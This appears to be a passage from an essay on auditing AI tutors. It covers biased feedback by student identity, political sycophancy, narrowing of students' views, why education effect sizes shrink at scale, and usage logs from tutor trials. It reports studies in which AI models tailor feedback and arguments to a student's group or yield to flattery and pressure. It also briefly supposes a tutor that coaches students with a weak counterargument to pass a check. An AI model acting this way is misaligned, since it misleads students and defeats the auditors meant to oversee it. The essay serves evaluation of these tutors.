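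Tan and colleagues also picked 20 words typical of the feedback for each label. Labelling a student an English language learner raised the share of these words, mostly about grammar and correctness, from 4.9% to 8.7%. For students labelled Black, the share of typical words, such as "powerful" and "systemic", rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback, so these figures are better for describing the differences than for proving them.

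Some of the feedback was closer to steering students' arguments. Half the essays were about whether a school should require community service, and one model suggested that a student labelled Asian could draw on a cultural perspective to argue that service takes time from academic work. Models encouraged girls to write with empathy and gave boys more comments about evidence. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that even replacing "he" with "she" in an essay could change the feedback, with small to medium effects. *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, by Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, found significant biases in how nine models chose and wrote teaching material, based on characteristics including income and national origin.

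Tutoring conversations are harder to compare because each reply affects the next. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the student and told five AI tutors different things about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. They drew the questions from a bank of 907 in mathematics and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. A second model judged the tutoring, including whether the tutor recognised mistakes and corrected them without discouraging or falsely reassuring the student.

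Zhao and colleagues measured the gaps on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means that every difference favours the same group. They treated a gap of 0.10 as large enough to matter. The largest average gap was 0.281, for first language in physics lessons with a version of DeepSeek-R1. The same gap was 0.206 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and income were generally smaller. These averages count the size of each gap regardless of which group did better, so chance differences in both directions add to them instead of cancelling out. The lesson topics also gave the models little opportunity for political or moral steering.

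For contested opinions, the best recent design comes from a study of general chatbots. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 American policy questions. It separately varied whether the user gave an opinion and whether the model had a description of the user's political group. When the model had neither, 9% of replies left out one side's facts or arguments. The share rose to 20% with only the description, 28% with only the opinion and 39% with both.

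The models that shifted most in response to the description tended to shift least in response to the opinion, so an auditor who varied only one could pass a tutor that would fail if the other were varied. Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion on a news item. A tutor might decline to give one, so the percentages may not apply to lessons.

The language of a question can affect a model's answer as much as who asks it. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 75,896 answers from 11 models about 21 disputed inventions, in 12 languages. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio, alone or alongside others, in 85% of answers in Russian but only about half of those in other languages. Guey and colleagues also included a dispute whose claimants are all associated with English, so any apparent language effect there would suggest noise. Auditors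 should likewise include some pairs of questions that ought to get the same answer.

Probes should also resemble students' real requests. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found more false history when models wrote social media posts, debate arguments and commemorative speeches than when they wrote textbook passages or checked facts. A tutor that explains a war accurately might still distort it when a student asks for help writing a speech about it.

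Students may also press a tutor to agree with them. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) built 3,240 short dialogues from 360 common misconceptions. The student defends the mistake with misplaced jargon, cites notes or a teacher, or begs the tutor not to say it is wrong. In the first tests, GPT-5.2 accepted the mistake more often after appeals to authority or feelings than after jargon, while jargon often misled Claude Sonnet 4.5. These dialogues are about facts, but an auditor could add the same kinds of pressure to a conversation about values.

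A paired probe tests only whether a tutor treats students differently, so a tutor that pushes everyone towards supporting nuclear power could pass. An auditor can catch this by submitting two equally good essays, one for nuclear power and one against, and comparing the praise each receives. People who hold each view should decide together whether the essays are equally good. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that political neutrality has no clear definition, so a single score for "bias" can hide a disagreement about what a fair tutor would say.

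Even a clearly biased reply is only a warning that students may have changed. Real students may skim it, disagree with it or hear the other side at home. The tutor may also know much less about real students than researchers told it in the test, and in Tan and colleagues' study, names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. Simulated students make different mistakes from real ones and ask for help differently. Some differences in the tutor's replies may be good teaching, such as using simpler words with a student who is new to English. Auditors should use a bad result to decide which questions to ask real students next.

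### When the average hides the change

Suppose twenty students rate their support for nuclear power from 0 to 10. Before the lessons, four students choose each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Afterwards, four choose each of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is still 5, but the spread of opinion has halved.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5 | 5 |
| Share in favour (above 5) | 40% | 40% |
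| Students with strong views (0–2 or 8–10) | 8 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A tutor could narrow the spread of students' views without changing the average or the share in favour. Only measuring the spread or counting strong views is sure to reveal this change. An audit would miss it if it reported only the average, or if it relied on a general inventory or a list experiment, which estimates the share in favour. Behavioural choices might reveal it if they required a strong view, such as volunteering to speak in a debate. Written arguments would reveal it only if students also began giving the same few reasons. Paired probes could miss it, because a tutor that gave supporters and opponents the same bland summary could pass them all.

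Careless answers add to the measured spread, which can hide part of a real change. If carelessness alone produced a standard deviation of 2 in the example, the measured spread would fall from 3.5 to 2.4, or by 29% instead of 50%. The spread also shrinks when most of a class moves towards one end of the scale, so auditors should report it alongside the average. Two groups of about 20 students are usually enough to detect a halving of the spread, but detecting a 20% reduction would take about 160 in each. These figures assume that classmates don't influence one another, but they do, so an audit would need more students.

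Auditors should measure the spread of students' views within each class and across the whole school. If one class comes to support nuclear power and another comes to oppose it, discussion within each class will suffer, even though the school as a whole looks as divided as before.

Opinions can also converge without a tutor. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of AI agents discussing an issue with agents working alone. The agents working alone lost 44% of the variance in their positions on average, and the groups ended up less diverse than that in 98 of 108 comparisons. The study didn't measure children's opinions, but its comparison with a baseline is worth copying. Students also influence one another, so the auditor needs to know how far opinions converge in similar classes without the tutor.

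*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that repeated exposure to the same framings could lead users to treat those framings as normal, and so narrow the range of views. Nobody appears to have measured this among students using an AI tutor. If the range narrows, the auditor still has to find out why, since students may just have corrected factual mistakes.

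### Good reasons or steering?

A student who has changed her mind for good reasons should usually be able to explain why someone would disagree with her. An auditor could ask students to write the best case against their own view, then have people who hold the opposing view mark it without knowing which students used the tutor. Able students will do better at this with or without the tutor, so the marks are useful only when compared with those of similar students who didn't have it.

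The auditor can then check whether the change persists after students read a good counterargument. Suppose average support for nuclear power is 6 among students who used the tutor and 5 among those who didn't. Both groups read a strong case against it and answer again a week later. If support falls to 5.5 and 4.5, the gap is still one point, and the change has lasted. If it falls to 4.6 and 4.5, most of the change seems to have depended on students not having heard the other side. Both groups must read the same case because a good argument can also lower support among students who didn't use the tutor.

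The two results can conflict. Students who can't state the opposing case but keep their view after hearing it may have learned loyalty to the view rather than an argument for it, which should worry an auditor more than a view that fades. Students who state the opposing case well and then move towards it may just be open-minded. A tutor could also prepare students for the test by teaching them a weak version of the opposing case and a ready answer to it, so the people marking the essays should hold the opposing view themselves.

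The test can't reveal a hidden aim, and it suits older students better than young children. It also hasn't been used to check AI tutors, so auditors should start with a small trial.

### A minimum set of value measures

Before students get the tutor, they should answer about ten questions on contested topics it will cover and five on topics it won't. They should answer them again at the end of the unit and some months later. A comparison group should answer the same questions at the same times. Someone other than their teacher should collect the answers, using codes instead of names to link each student's responses. The audit should report the average and the spread for every topic.

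At the end of the unit, students should also spend half an hour writing the best case for their own view and the best case against it. The markers should not know which students used the tutor. If opinions have moved, the auditor should add the counterargument test. The auditor should run paired probes and the comparison of opposing essays on every new version of the tutor, because these take only days and may catch a slant before students see much of it. A general inventory is worth adding once a year if students use the tutor in most subjects.

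These measures are much weaker than the ones for reasoning. People broadly agree that losing the ability to solve a problem is harmful, and a delayed test measures that loss fairly directly. But they don't agree on which changes in values are harmful, students can hide their real views, and the test for good reasons is unproven. The effects are also likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 SD, at the lower end of those in the Chinese textbook study, an audit would need nearly 1,600 students in each group, or about 1,000 if students' earlier answers predicted their later ones fairly well. A clear shift on these measures is a good reason to investigate a tutor, but finding no shift would not justify telling parents that the tutor has no effect on their children's values.

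## Why effects reported in education studies shrink at scale

A school choosing an AI tutor often sees results from a small study that the vendor helped run. If students in that study gained 0.40 SD, the school's students will probably gain much less, even if the vendor hid nothing. Auditors need to know roughly how much less so they can compare the school's results with a realistic forecast. The errors that contribute to this gap also distort reports of harm.

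### How much smaller the effects get

The best evidence that effects shrink at scale comes from human tutoring. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.42 SD. The gain fell from 0.55 SD in programmes for fewer than 100 students to 0.32 SD for 100 to 399, 0.25 SD for 400 to 999, and 0.14 SD for 1,000 or more. In American programmes evaluated with standardised tests from outside the research team, the gain was 0.21 SD for 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for 1,000 or more. Only nine of the 265 trials were that large, so the last figure is rough.

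Some recent programmes have had even smaller effects. Kraft and colleagues describe a study in which more than 12,000 students in eight American school districts received tutoring or small-group teaching. The students gained 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither clearly different from zero. In Nashville, where the district used its own teachers as tutors and students attended often, reading scores rose by 0.09 SD but mathematics scores didn't rise. These studies didn't assign students randomly, but their results fit the pattern in the trials.

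Other kinds of programme also tend to have small effects in large trials. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 trials, with 1.2 million students in total, funded by England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and the US National Center for Education Evaluation. Both funders test programmes that already look promising, hire independent evaluators and publish every result. The average gain was 0.06 SD. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) reports a median gain of 0.10 SD in randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries.

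An AI tutor avoids one cause of the decline, because a company can serve another thousand students without hiring more tutors. But those students may need the tutor less than the first ones did, or ignore it. Khanmigo's estimated gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year is close to the average in the large trials.

### What inflates the early results

The best-documented cause of this shrinkage is the use of tests made by the researchers. If a tutor teaches factorising with drawings of rectangles and the researchers' test uses the same drawings, its students have an advantage that they would lose in an ordinary exam. Cheung and Slavin (2016) compared 645 studies of school programmes and, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. Kraft and colleagues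 estimate that, in the tutoring trials they analysed, researcher-made tests add 0.22 SD to the measured effect after allowing for other differences between studies.

Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) examined separately who wrote a test and how much of a subject it covers. EdCentral reports that they used 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies and found larger effects when the people who wrote the test potentially had a stake in the programme. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, cite Wolf and Harbatkin's median effects of 0.17 SD on narrow tests and 0.10 SD on broad ones.

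In Cheung and Slavin's comparison, small studies also found effects about twice as large as large studies did. Some of this difference may be real, because small programmes can choose the students who stand to gain most and supervise the teaching closely. They also tend to offer more help. In the tutoring trials, programmes for 100 to 399 students provided 39 hours on average, compared with 27 hours in programmes for 1,000 or more. But when Kraft and colleagues adjusted for differences in programme design and study methods, the link between size and effect weakened by only about 30%. Chance can also exaggerate the effects found in small studies, as explained in the next part of this section.

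The evidence on short studies is thinner. A study that ends after an hour or a week can't measure what students forget later or whether the effect fades as the novelty wears off, and its test usually covers only what students have just learned. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about a quarter of the benefit of AI disappeared within a week. However, Kraft and colleagues found no consistent relationship between hours of tutoring and the size of the effect, so there is no good basis for reducing the effects reported in short studies by a standard amount.

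A weak control group can make an ordinary tutor look excellent. Suppose an hour with an AI tutor raises scores by five marks, and an hour of worksheet practice raises them by four. A researcher who compares the tutor with no extra study will report a gain of five marks, but a school that replaces its worksheets with the tutor will gain only one. Both results are correct, but the school's decision depends on the second. Lawson and colleagues' review of ChatGPT experiments suggests this problem is common, since few of the comparisons clearly gave both groups similar practice and study time.

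Studies of selected students can mislead even when the researchers measure everything correctly. The most familiar problem is that keen students volunteer. Cheung and Slavin, quoted by Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, found an average effect of 0.23 SD in studies without random assignment and 0.16 SD in randomised ones. Sims and colleagues are more optimistic about studies that compare whole schools and have good records of earlier scores. In 14 English primary-school programmes, such comparisons typically came within 0.03 SD of the randomised results. It is much harder to correct for choices by individual students, who often decide for themselves how much to use an AI tutor.

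Studying only low scorers can also inflate an effect size, because their marks tend to have a smaller SD than those of the whole year group. If a tutor adds three marks, the effect is 0.20 SD in a year group with an SD of 15 marks, but 0.30 SD in a group of low scorers with an SD of 10. Of the tutoring studies Kraft and colleagues reviewed, 89% concerned programmes aimed at low-performing students. Auditors can avoid this error by dividing the gain by the SD of the whole year group and also reporting it in marks.

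Developers' help during a trial can also improve its results. In the EEF's trials, the average effect was 0.05 SD when researchers tested a programme under favourable conditions, and 0.01 SD under everyday conditions with less oversight from the developer. The second average comes from only 23 effect sizes, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. For AI tutors, this help may include staff who fix bad replies, training for teachers or reminders to students. A school should ask whether the price includes this help.

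Cheung and Slavin found that each study feature they examined was still related to effect size after they controlled for the others. But their figures are averages across many programmes, so an auditor can't halve an effect once for every weakness in a study. A particular small study with a homemade test may be accurate.

### How small studies exaggerate

Suppose a tutor truly raises scores by 0.10 SD and many teams run identical trials of it, each with a standard error of 0.12 SD. A simple trial with about 140 students in each group would have that standard error. To be statistically significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

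1.96 × 0.12 = 0.235 SD

Any significant gain that a team reports must therefore be at least 0.235 SD, or 2.35 times the true effect. A team that estimated the effect correctly, at 0.10 SD, would report no significant effect. If readers hear only about significant gains, they will never see an accurate estimate.

Larger trials greatly reduce the problem. The true effect is 0.10 SD in every row of this table.

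| Students in each group | Standard error | Smallest significant gain | Trials finding a significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 0.12 | 0.235 | 13% | 0.30 |
| About 560 | 0.06 | 0.118 | 38% | 0.16 |
| About 2,200 | 0.03 | 0.059 | 92% | 0.105 |

Google's trial in Sierra Leone shows why this matters for AI tutors. The trial included many pupils, but the researchers assigned whole classes, of which there were only 48, so the standard error was about 0.12 SD. The reported gain of 0.258 SD is only just significant. If the true gain were 0.10 SD, the median that Evans and Yuan found, a trial this precise would have about a 13% chance of finding a significant gain, and any significant estimate would be more than double the true gain. The true gain may well be larger than 0.10 SD, but the trial is weak evidence that it is as large as 0.258 SD.

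Promising results from real trials appear to overstate the true effects. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) examines 22 EEF trials with results good enough to interest the funder in a second trial. The size of the overstatement depends on what one assumes about the true effects. The estimates were 52% too large on average if the true effects resemble those in studies of similar programmes, which the researchers could find for only eight of the trials. They were 5.55 times too large if the true effects resemble those in the American government's trials. The chance that a promising programme did harm was between 1% and 16% on average.

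A second trial can have a disappointing result even if every teacher uses the programme perfectly. When a product's benefits shrink, vendors often blame schools for using it badly. Sometimes they are right, but auditors should first check whether the original estimate was precise enough to believe.

### What counts as a large effect

Many researchers still judge effect sizes by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's scale, on which 0.2 standard deviations (SD) is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Kraft (2020) points out that Cohen based these thresholds on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. For randomised trials that measure school achievement with standardised tests, Kraft proposes calling an effect small below 0.05 SD, medium from 0.05 to just under 0.20 SD, and large at 0.20 SD or more.

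Khanmigo's estimated gain is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, but medium on Kraft's scale. Kraft also wants schools to consider a programme's cost and whether it can expand. A gain of 0.06 SD from cheap software could be better value than 0.15 SD from expensive human tutoring. In a later paper, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft found that 36% of effects on standardised tests in randomised trials were below 0.05 SD, so a tutor with almost no effect would not be unusual.

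The benchmarks don't apply to tests made for a particular study, where an effect of 0.20 SD is easier to reach. They can also be used to judge harm. If schools would welcome a gain of 0.15 SD on a standardised test, they should take a loss of the same size just as seriously.

Claims about AI tutors often cite a result from the 1980s, when doctoral students of the education researcher Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (SD), enough to take an average student past about 98% of an ordinary class. The studies were small, and later research does not support that figure as a normal result of tutoring. Kraft and colleagues found an average gain of 0.42 SD, and they would expect most individual programmes to fall between a loss of 0.31 SD and a gain of 1.16 SD. The average gains they consider realistic for large programmes are about a tenth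 of Bloom's figure.

*AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, a study of pharmacy students, still cites Bloom's result in support of its AI tutors. Students who actively used one of the tutors scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant, and students who choose to use a tutor may already be more diligent.

Studies sometimes misstate the units of an effect. *AI-Powered Problem- and Case-based Learning in Medical and Dental Education* pools four studies with 212 students and describes an effect of 0.46 SD as a 46% improvement in knowledge. If the comparison group averaged 60 marks with an SD of 10, that effect would be 4.6 marks, an improvement of about 8%.

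### The Harvard physics trial

The best-known favourable trial of an AI tutor, reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), took place in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The researchers built the tutor using the same teaching principles as the course. In the first week, half the students studied a lesson at home with the tutor while the others had an active-learning class, in which students work on problems during the session. The groups swapped the following week. The researchers tested students on the content of each lesson immediately before and after it.

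The median score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. The researchers estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 SD, using a method that, as Shimabukuro (2025) explains, allows for students who scored too close to the maximum to show their full gain. They also reported that the median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class. They calculated these gains, 1.75 and 0.75, by subtracting the median score before the lessons, 2.75, from each group's median afterwards.

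*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) uses the trial's public data to compare each student's score with their own earlier score. Measured this way, the median gain was about 1.58 points with the tutor, 31% more than the 1.21 points in class. Only 122 of the 194 students have results from both lessons, and among them the predicted score was 16% higher after the AI lesson than after the class. Students still did clearly better with the tutor, but "more than double" is a poor estimate of how much more they learned.

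Miller told the Harvard Gazette (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught", so a weak control group can't easily explain the result. The difference was also far too large to put down to chance. The main reasons for caution are that the researchers built the tutor, the test matched the lesson, students took the test right after the lesson, and Harvard students are unusually able.

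The trial supports predicting that a carefully built tutor can introduce a topic to strong university students at least as well as a good class, when they are tested straight afterwards. It does not support predicting an effect of 0.73 SD on a school's yearly exams, or any effect for a general chatbot that gives out answers. It also didn't test whether students could solve unfamiliar problems a month later. Many students had learned one topic with the tutor and another in class, so the researchers could have used a delayed test to compare what they remembered of each.

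Kestin and colleagues suggest using the tutor to introduce material before class, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and group work. The proposal is sensible, but a school that tried it would need to test the advanced skills too, because the benefit would depend on how teachers used that time.

### Losses that an inflated gain can hide

Suppose a vendor tests students on twelve questions like those the tutor taught and twelve unfamiliar ones. If scores rise by three marks on the familiar questions and fall by one on the unfamiliar ones, the total rises by two. The vendor could truthfully report a gain even though students became worse at reasoning through new problems. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the loss.

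Overestimating a gain can also lead a school to accept too much harm. A head teacher might tolerate a loss of 0.10 SD in reasoning for a gain of 0.40 SD in algebra. That trade looks unwise if the true gain in algebra is only 0.08 SD.

Broad standardised tests are less prone to inflating effects, but they can understate harm because they include questions on topics the tutor didn't cover. Suppose a tutor covers the topics of eight questions on a 40-question exam, and lowers students' scores on those eight by one mark in total. If scores on the eight questions have an SD of two marks, the loss is 0.5 SD. On the full exam, with an SD of eight marks, the same loss is only 0.125 SD, which a small audit could easily miss.

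Sims and colleagues recommend more use of tests closely matched to what an intervention is meant to change, because they make effects easier to detect. They note that the Nuffield Early Language Intervention, one of only two EEF programmes with consistent effects across trials, is unusual in using such tests. For an AI tutor, the best compromise is a narrow test of the skill at risk, written by someone independent of the vendor, followed by a broader exam to judge how much any loss matters.

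Small studies exaggerate harm for the same reason they exaggerate benefit. If a tutor truly lowers scores by 0.10 SD and the standard error is 0.12, a measured loss must be at least 0.235 SD to be significant. Even a tutor that raises scores by 0.10 SD would appear to lower them in about one such trial in five, though the apparent loss would almost never be significant.

Findings of harm need the same scrutiny as findings of benefit. The American fraction experiments, for instance, used the researchers' own questions and tested people minutes after they lost access to the AI assistant. The loss of 0.20 SD in the better-designed experiment is good evidence that harm is possible, but a poor estimate of the loss a school would see at the end of the school year. An auditor who finds a loss like this should soon measure it again in a larger group, since students may be losing ground in the meantime.

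### Discounting a forecast

Before a tutor's release, auditors should publish a forecast of its effect and the rule they used to make it. *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022), a guide from the US education department's research arm, offers a suitable approach. An evaluator chooses a set of earlier studies and combines their results with the new estimate. In its summary of the guide, the CREATE Adult Skills Network says researchers should report both the original estimate and the "shrunken" one.

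In its simplest form, the calculation is

forecast = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = spread² ÷ (spread² + SE²)

The prior is the average effect of similar programmes, and the spread is the standard deviation of their true effects. The weight w given to a trial lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more precise trials.

For the tutor in Sierra Leone, an auditor might use Evans and Yuan's median of 0.10 SD as the prior and assume a spread of 0.10 SD. With a standard error of 0.12, w is about 0.41, and the measured gain of 0.258 SD becomes a forecast of 0.16 SD, with a 95% range of about 0.01 to 0.32 SD. A spread of 0.20 SD would raise the forecast to 0.22 SD, so the auditor has to choose the spread before seeing the trial's result.

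If the vendor has only results from a test made for the study, the auditor could first halve both the estimate and its standard error, following Cheung and Slavin's average. This correction is crude, and results from an independent test should replace it as soon as possible. The forecast also applies only to schools and uses like those in the trial, so no formula can turn the Harvard result into a forecast for ten-year-olds learning fractions.

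Tests of this kind of correction in medicine are encouraging. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023) quotes a comparison on medical trials in which shrunken estimates were more accurate than the originals, both overall and among significant results. Nobody has yet shown that the rule works as well for AI tutors, so auditors should compare its forecasts with measured effects across many tutors. The prior is too optimistic if the effects consistently fall below the forecasts, and too pessimistic if they consistently exceed them.

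Auditors should apply this rule more cautiously to harmful effects. If the Sierra Leone trial had found a loss of 0.258 SD, the rule would have forecast a loss of only 0.05 SD. That would be too reassuring, because few of the programmes used to set the prior could do students' work for them, so their results may understate the risk. A prior centred on zero would give a forecast loss of 0.11 SD. Auditors should report both forecasts and arrange a larger test, and shouldn't use either forecast to dismiss the loss.

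### Would a discount punish good tutors?

A vendor could fairly object that some tutors work much better than average, and that a uniform discount would treat them like the failures. Halving every result has this flaw because it ignores the strength of the evidence. If the Sierra Leone trial had measured the same gain with a standard error of 0.03, halving would still give a forecast of 0.13 SD, while the weighted rule would give 0.24 SD.

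*A Recipe for Disappointment* (Simpson, 2022) shows that correcting for precision can change which programme looks best. For example, one tutor might have an estimated effect of 0.30 SD from a small trial with a standard error of 0.12, and another 0.20 SD from a large trial with a standard error of 0.03. With the same prior and spread as before, the forecasts are 0.18 and 0.19 SD. The second tutor is now slightly ahead because its estimate is more precise and so shrinks less.

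The weighted rule can still be unfair to a small company that has an excellent tutor but can't afford a large trial. The forecast for its tutor will be too low, and some schools may choose a worse product. Public money for independent trials would help, and so would letting the company start in a few schools and replacing the forecast with measured results as they arrive. A new tutor version may also be much better than anything in the earlier studies, which is a reason to update the prior often.

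Taking every vendor's estimate at face value would also be unfair. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, argues that careful researchers struggle to compete with those who routinely overestimate effects. Similarly, a tutor company that ran one large trial and reported an effect of 0.10 SD would lose sales to a company that ran several small trials and advertised the best result. Under the weighted rule, the first company's estimate would shrink very little, and the second company would have a good reason to pay for a larger trial.

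## Checking what students and teachers actually did with the tutor

Any forecast of a tutor's effect assumes that students will use it about as much as students did in earlier trials, and in similar ways. If the measured effect falls short of the forecast, the tutor may be worse than expected, or students may hardly have used it. The test scores could be the same in both cases, so auditors also need to know what students and teachers did between the tests.

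Implementation fidelity is how closely actual use of the tutor matched the use its designers intended. High fidelity doesn't make a tutor good, because students can use a badly designed tutor exactly as intended. Auditors should ask the vendor to write down the intended use before release. Otherwise, a vendor with disappointing results can change the intended use afterwards, for example from twenty minutes a week to an hour.

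### What the logs can show

Evaluators usually divide fidelity into adherence to the plan, amount of use, quality of delivery, students' response, and difference from the comparison group. An AI tutor's logs record much of this. Auditors should also record the tutor's version and settings.

| Part of fidelity | Question | What the logs can show | What the logs leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Did teachers and students follow the plan? | Which classes opened the tutor, when, and for which assigned work | Whether the teacher discussed the work in class |
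| Amount of use | How much tutoring did each student get? | Days, conversations and problems per student each week, including weeks with none | Whether a logged-in student was paying attention |
| Quality | Did the tutor teach as designed? | Share of replies that gave the answer away, contained a mistake or asked a guiding question | Whether that teaching suited the student |
| Student response | What did students do with the replies? | Share of messages containing a question, an explanation, a bare answer or a demand for the solution | Thinking on paper or aloud |
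| Difference from the comparison group | What did the other students have instead? | Use of the tutor by students who weren't meant to have it | Their lessons, other software and general chatbots |
| Version and settings | Which tutor did each student get? | Model, instructions, mode and interface, by class and date | Changes the supplier didn't record |

Adherence often depends on teachers. Eedi, the mathematics platform that took part in the LearnLM trial, reports that in an earlier trial that "did not work", only 33% of teachers used its product in the classroom and most just set homework on it. A vendor has an interest in blaming a failed trial on how teachers used its product, so auditors should take such figures directly from the logs.

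Auditors should measure use by completed problems or stories as well as by time logged in, though students can click through problems without thinking. These records can come from several schools. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) combines records from a course website and its built-in AI tutor at several colleges, whereas most earlier studies covered a few courses, usually in science and engineering, at one institution.

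### How pupils used Khanmigo

The most detailed record of this kind comes from Oreopoulos and Low. They tested Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years from 2024 to 2026. The schools already gave pupils who were behind in mathematics a daily small-group session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available to coach them without giving answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons.

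Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 SD more per school year on the district's mathematics test, averaged over both years. The difference was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The two-year average is not quite significant at the 5% level, and the result of the researchers' main analysis, which measures gains term by term, is borderline.

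For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to records of their exercises. Of these pupils, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions with a mistake. A school that counted every pupil who had ever used the tutor would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting AI tutoring.

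Most messages were brief. Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions made up 39.4% of them, and clicks on suggested prompts another 24.2%. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Messages such as "idk" or demands for the answer made up 12.6%, and the remaining 9.3% were off-task, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza. The bare answers are hard to interpret because a question like "What is 6 × 8?" needs only a number in reply.

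The tutor also changed during the trial. Pupils had to click an icon to open the chat until 29 January 2026, when Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages, so the extra click was probably not the main obstacle. Khan Academy has since introduced a larger redesign that makes Khanmigo part of the practice itself. The trial therefore covered a version that the company's partner districts no longer use, and an audit of the new one would need its own records of use.

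### Why the gain can't be credited to the AI

The randomised trial measured the effect of replacing schools' usual remedial sessions with the whole Khan Academy programme. Pupils got Khanmigo and about half an hour a week of practice on the platform, with exercises matched to their test scores and a record of which skills they had mastered. Any of these could have raised scores. In 14 of the 18 schools, some comparison classes used other practice software, so the trial also didn't compare using software with using none.

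The size of the gain is no evidence that Khanmigo mattered. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. They cite an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, in which Eames and colleagues found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and about 0.009 SD per hour in the most efficient classrooms.

Within the Khanmigo grades, pupils who mastered more skills each week made larger gains. Pupils who chatted more did too, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. This evidence is weaker because pupils weren't randomly assigned to chat more, and a good conversation might have helped them master a skill.

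None of this proves that Khanmigo was useless, because a tutor that pupils seldom consult can't raise the average much, however well it teaches. Researchers would need a third group of classes with the same Khan Academy practice but no Khanmigo to isolate its effect. Auditors of any tutor bundled with practice software should insist on such a group, because the tutor's harms are as hard to trace as its benefits. If the exercises raised scores by 0.10 SD and the chatbot lowered them by 0.04 SD, the school would see only a gain of 0.06 SD.

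### Comparing heavy and light users

When the average effect is small, evaluators may be tempted to look only at students who used the tutor a lot. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a comparison based on how much pupils used Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that works through text, speech and a virtual whiteboard. Goblins reached 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equated this with about three extra months of learning.

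Teachers decided which pupils would use Goblins, and keener pupils may have finished more of their problems, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference. A comparison like this can make a useless tutor look good. Suppose a tutor has no effect on marks, and a year group has 50 keen pupils, who average 60 marks, and 50 others, who average 50. If 35 of the keen pupils and 15 of the others use the tutor heavily, heavy users will average 57 marks and light users 53.

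This kind of selection happens with real AI tutors. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Pupils had scheduled time to use the tutor, and the supplier said they would typically need 30 minutes a week to benefit. Only 60.7% of the pupils left to use it independently in one district, and 53.3% in the other, ever used it. Average use in the two districts was about two and five minutes a week. Pupils who used the tutor tended to have higher scores and were less likely to receive special education services, so comparing them with non-users would have overstated the tutor's benefit.

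Selection can also make a tutor look harmful. This may have happened at Carnegie Mellon, where less confident students sent the chatbot more messages. If the 35 heavy users in the example had been the struggling pupils, the same ineffective tutor would have appeared to lower their scores by four marks.

Robinson and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning some pupils a human helper, who encouraged them to use the AI tutor but didn't teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other. Pupils with a helper read 71% to 80% more stories on the platform, but their reading scores didn't improve. This isn't strong evidence that the tutor teaches poorly, because the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole study in one district and 98 minutes in the other.

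Researchers call low use of educational software the "five percent problem" because, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use a product as much as its makers recommend. If those students gained 0.30 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across the school would be 0.015 SD. With Goblins, half the pupils met one standard of two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week, which Barshay calls a more common recommendation.

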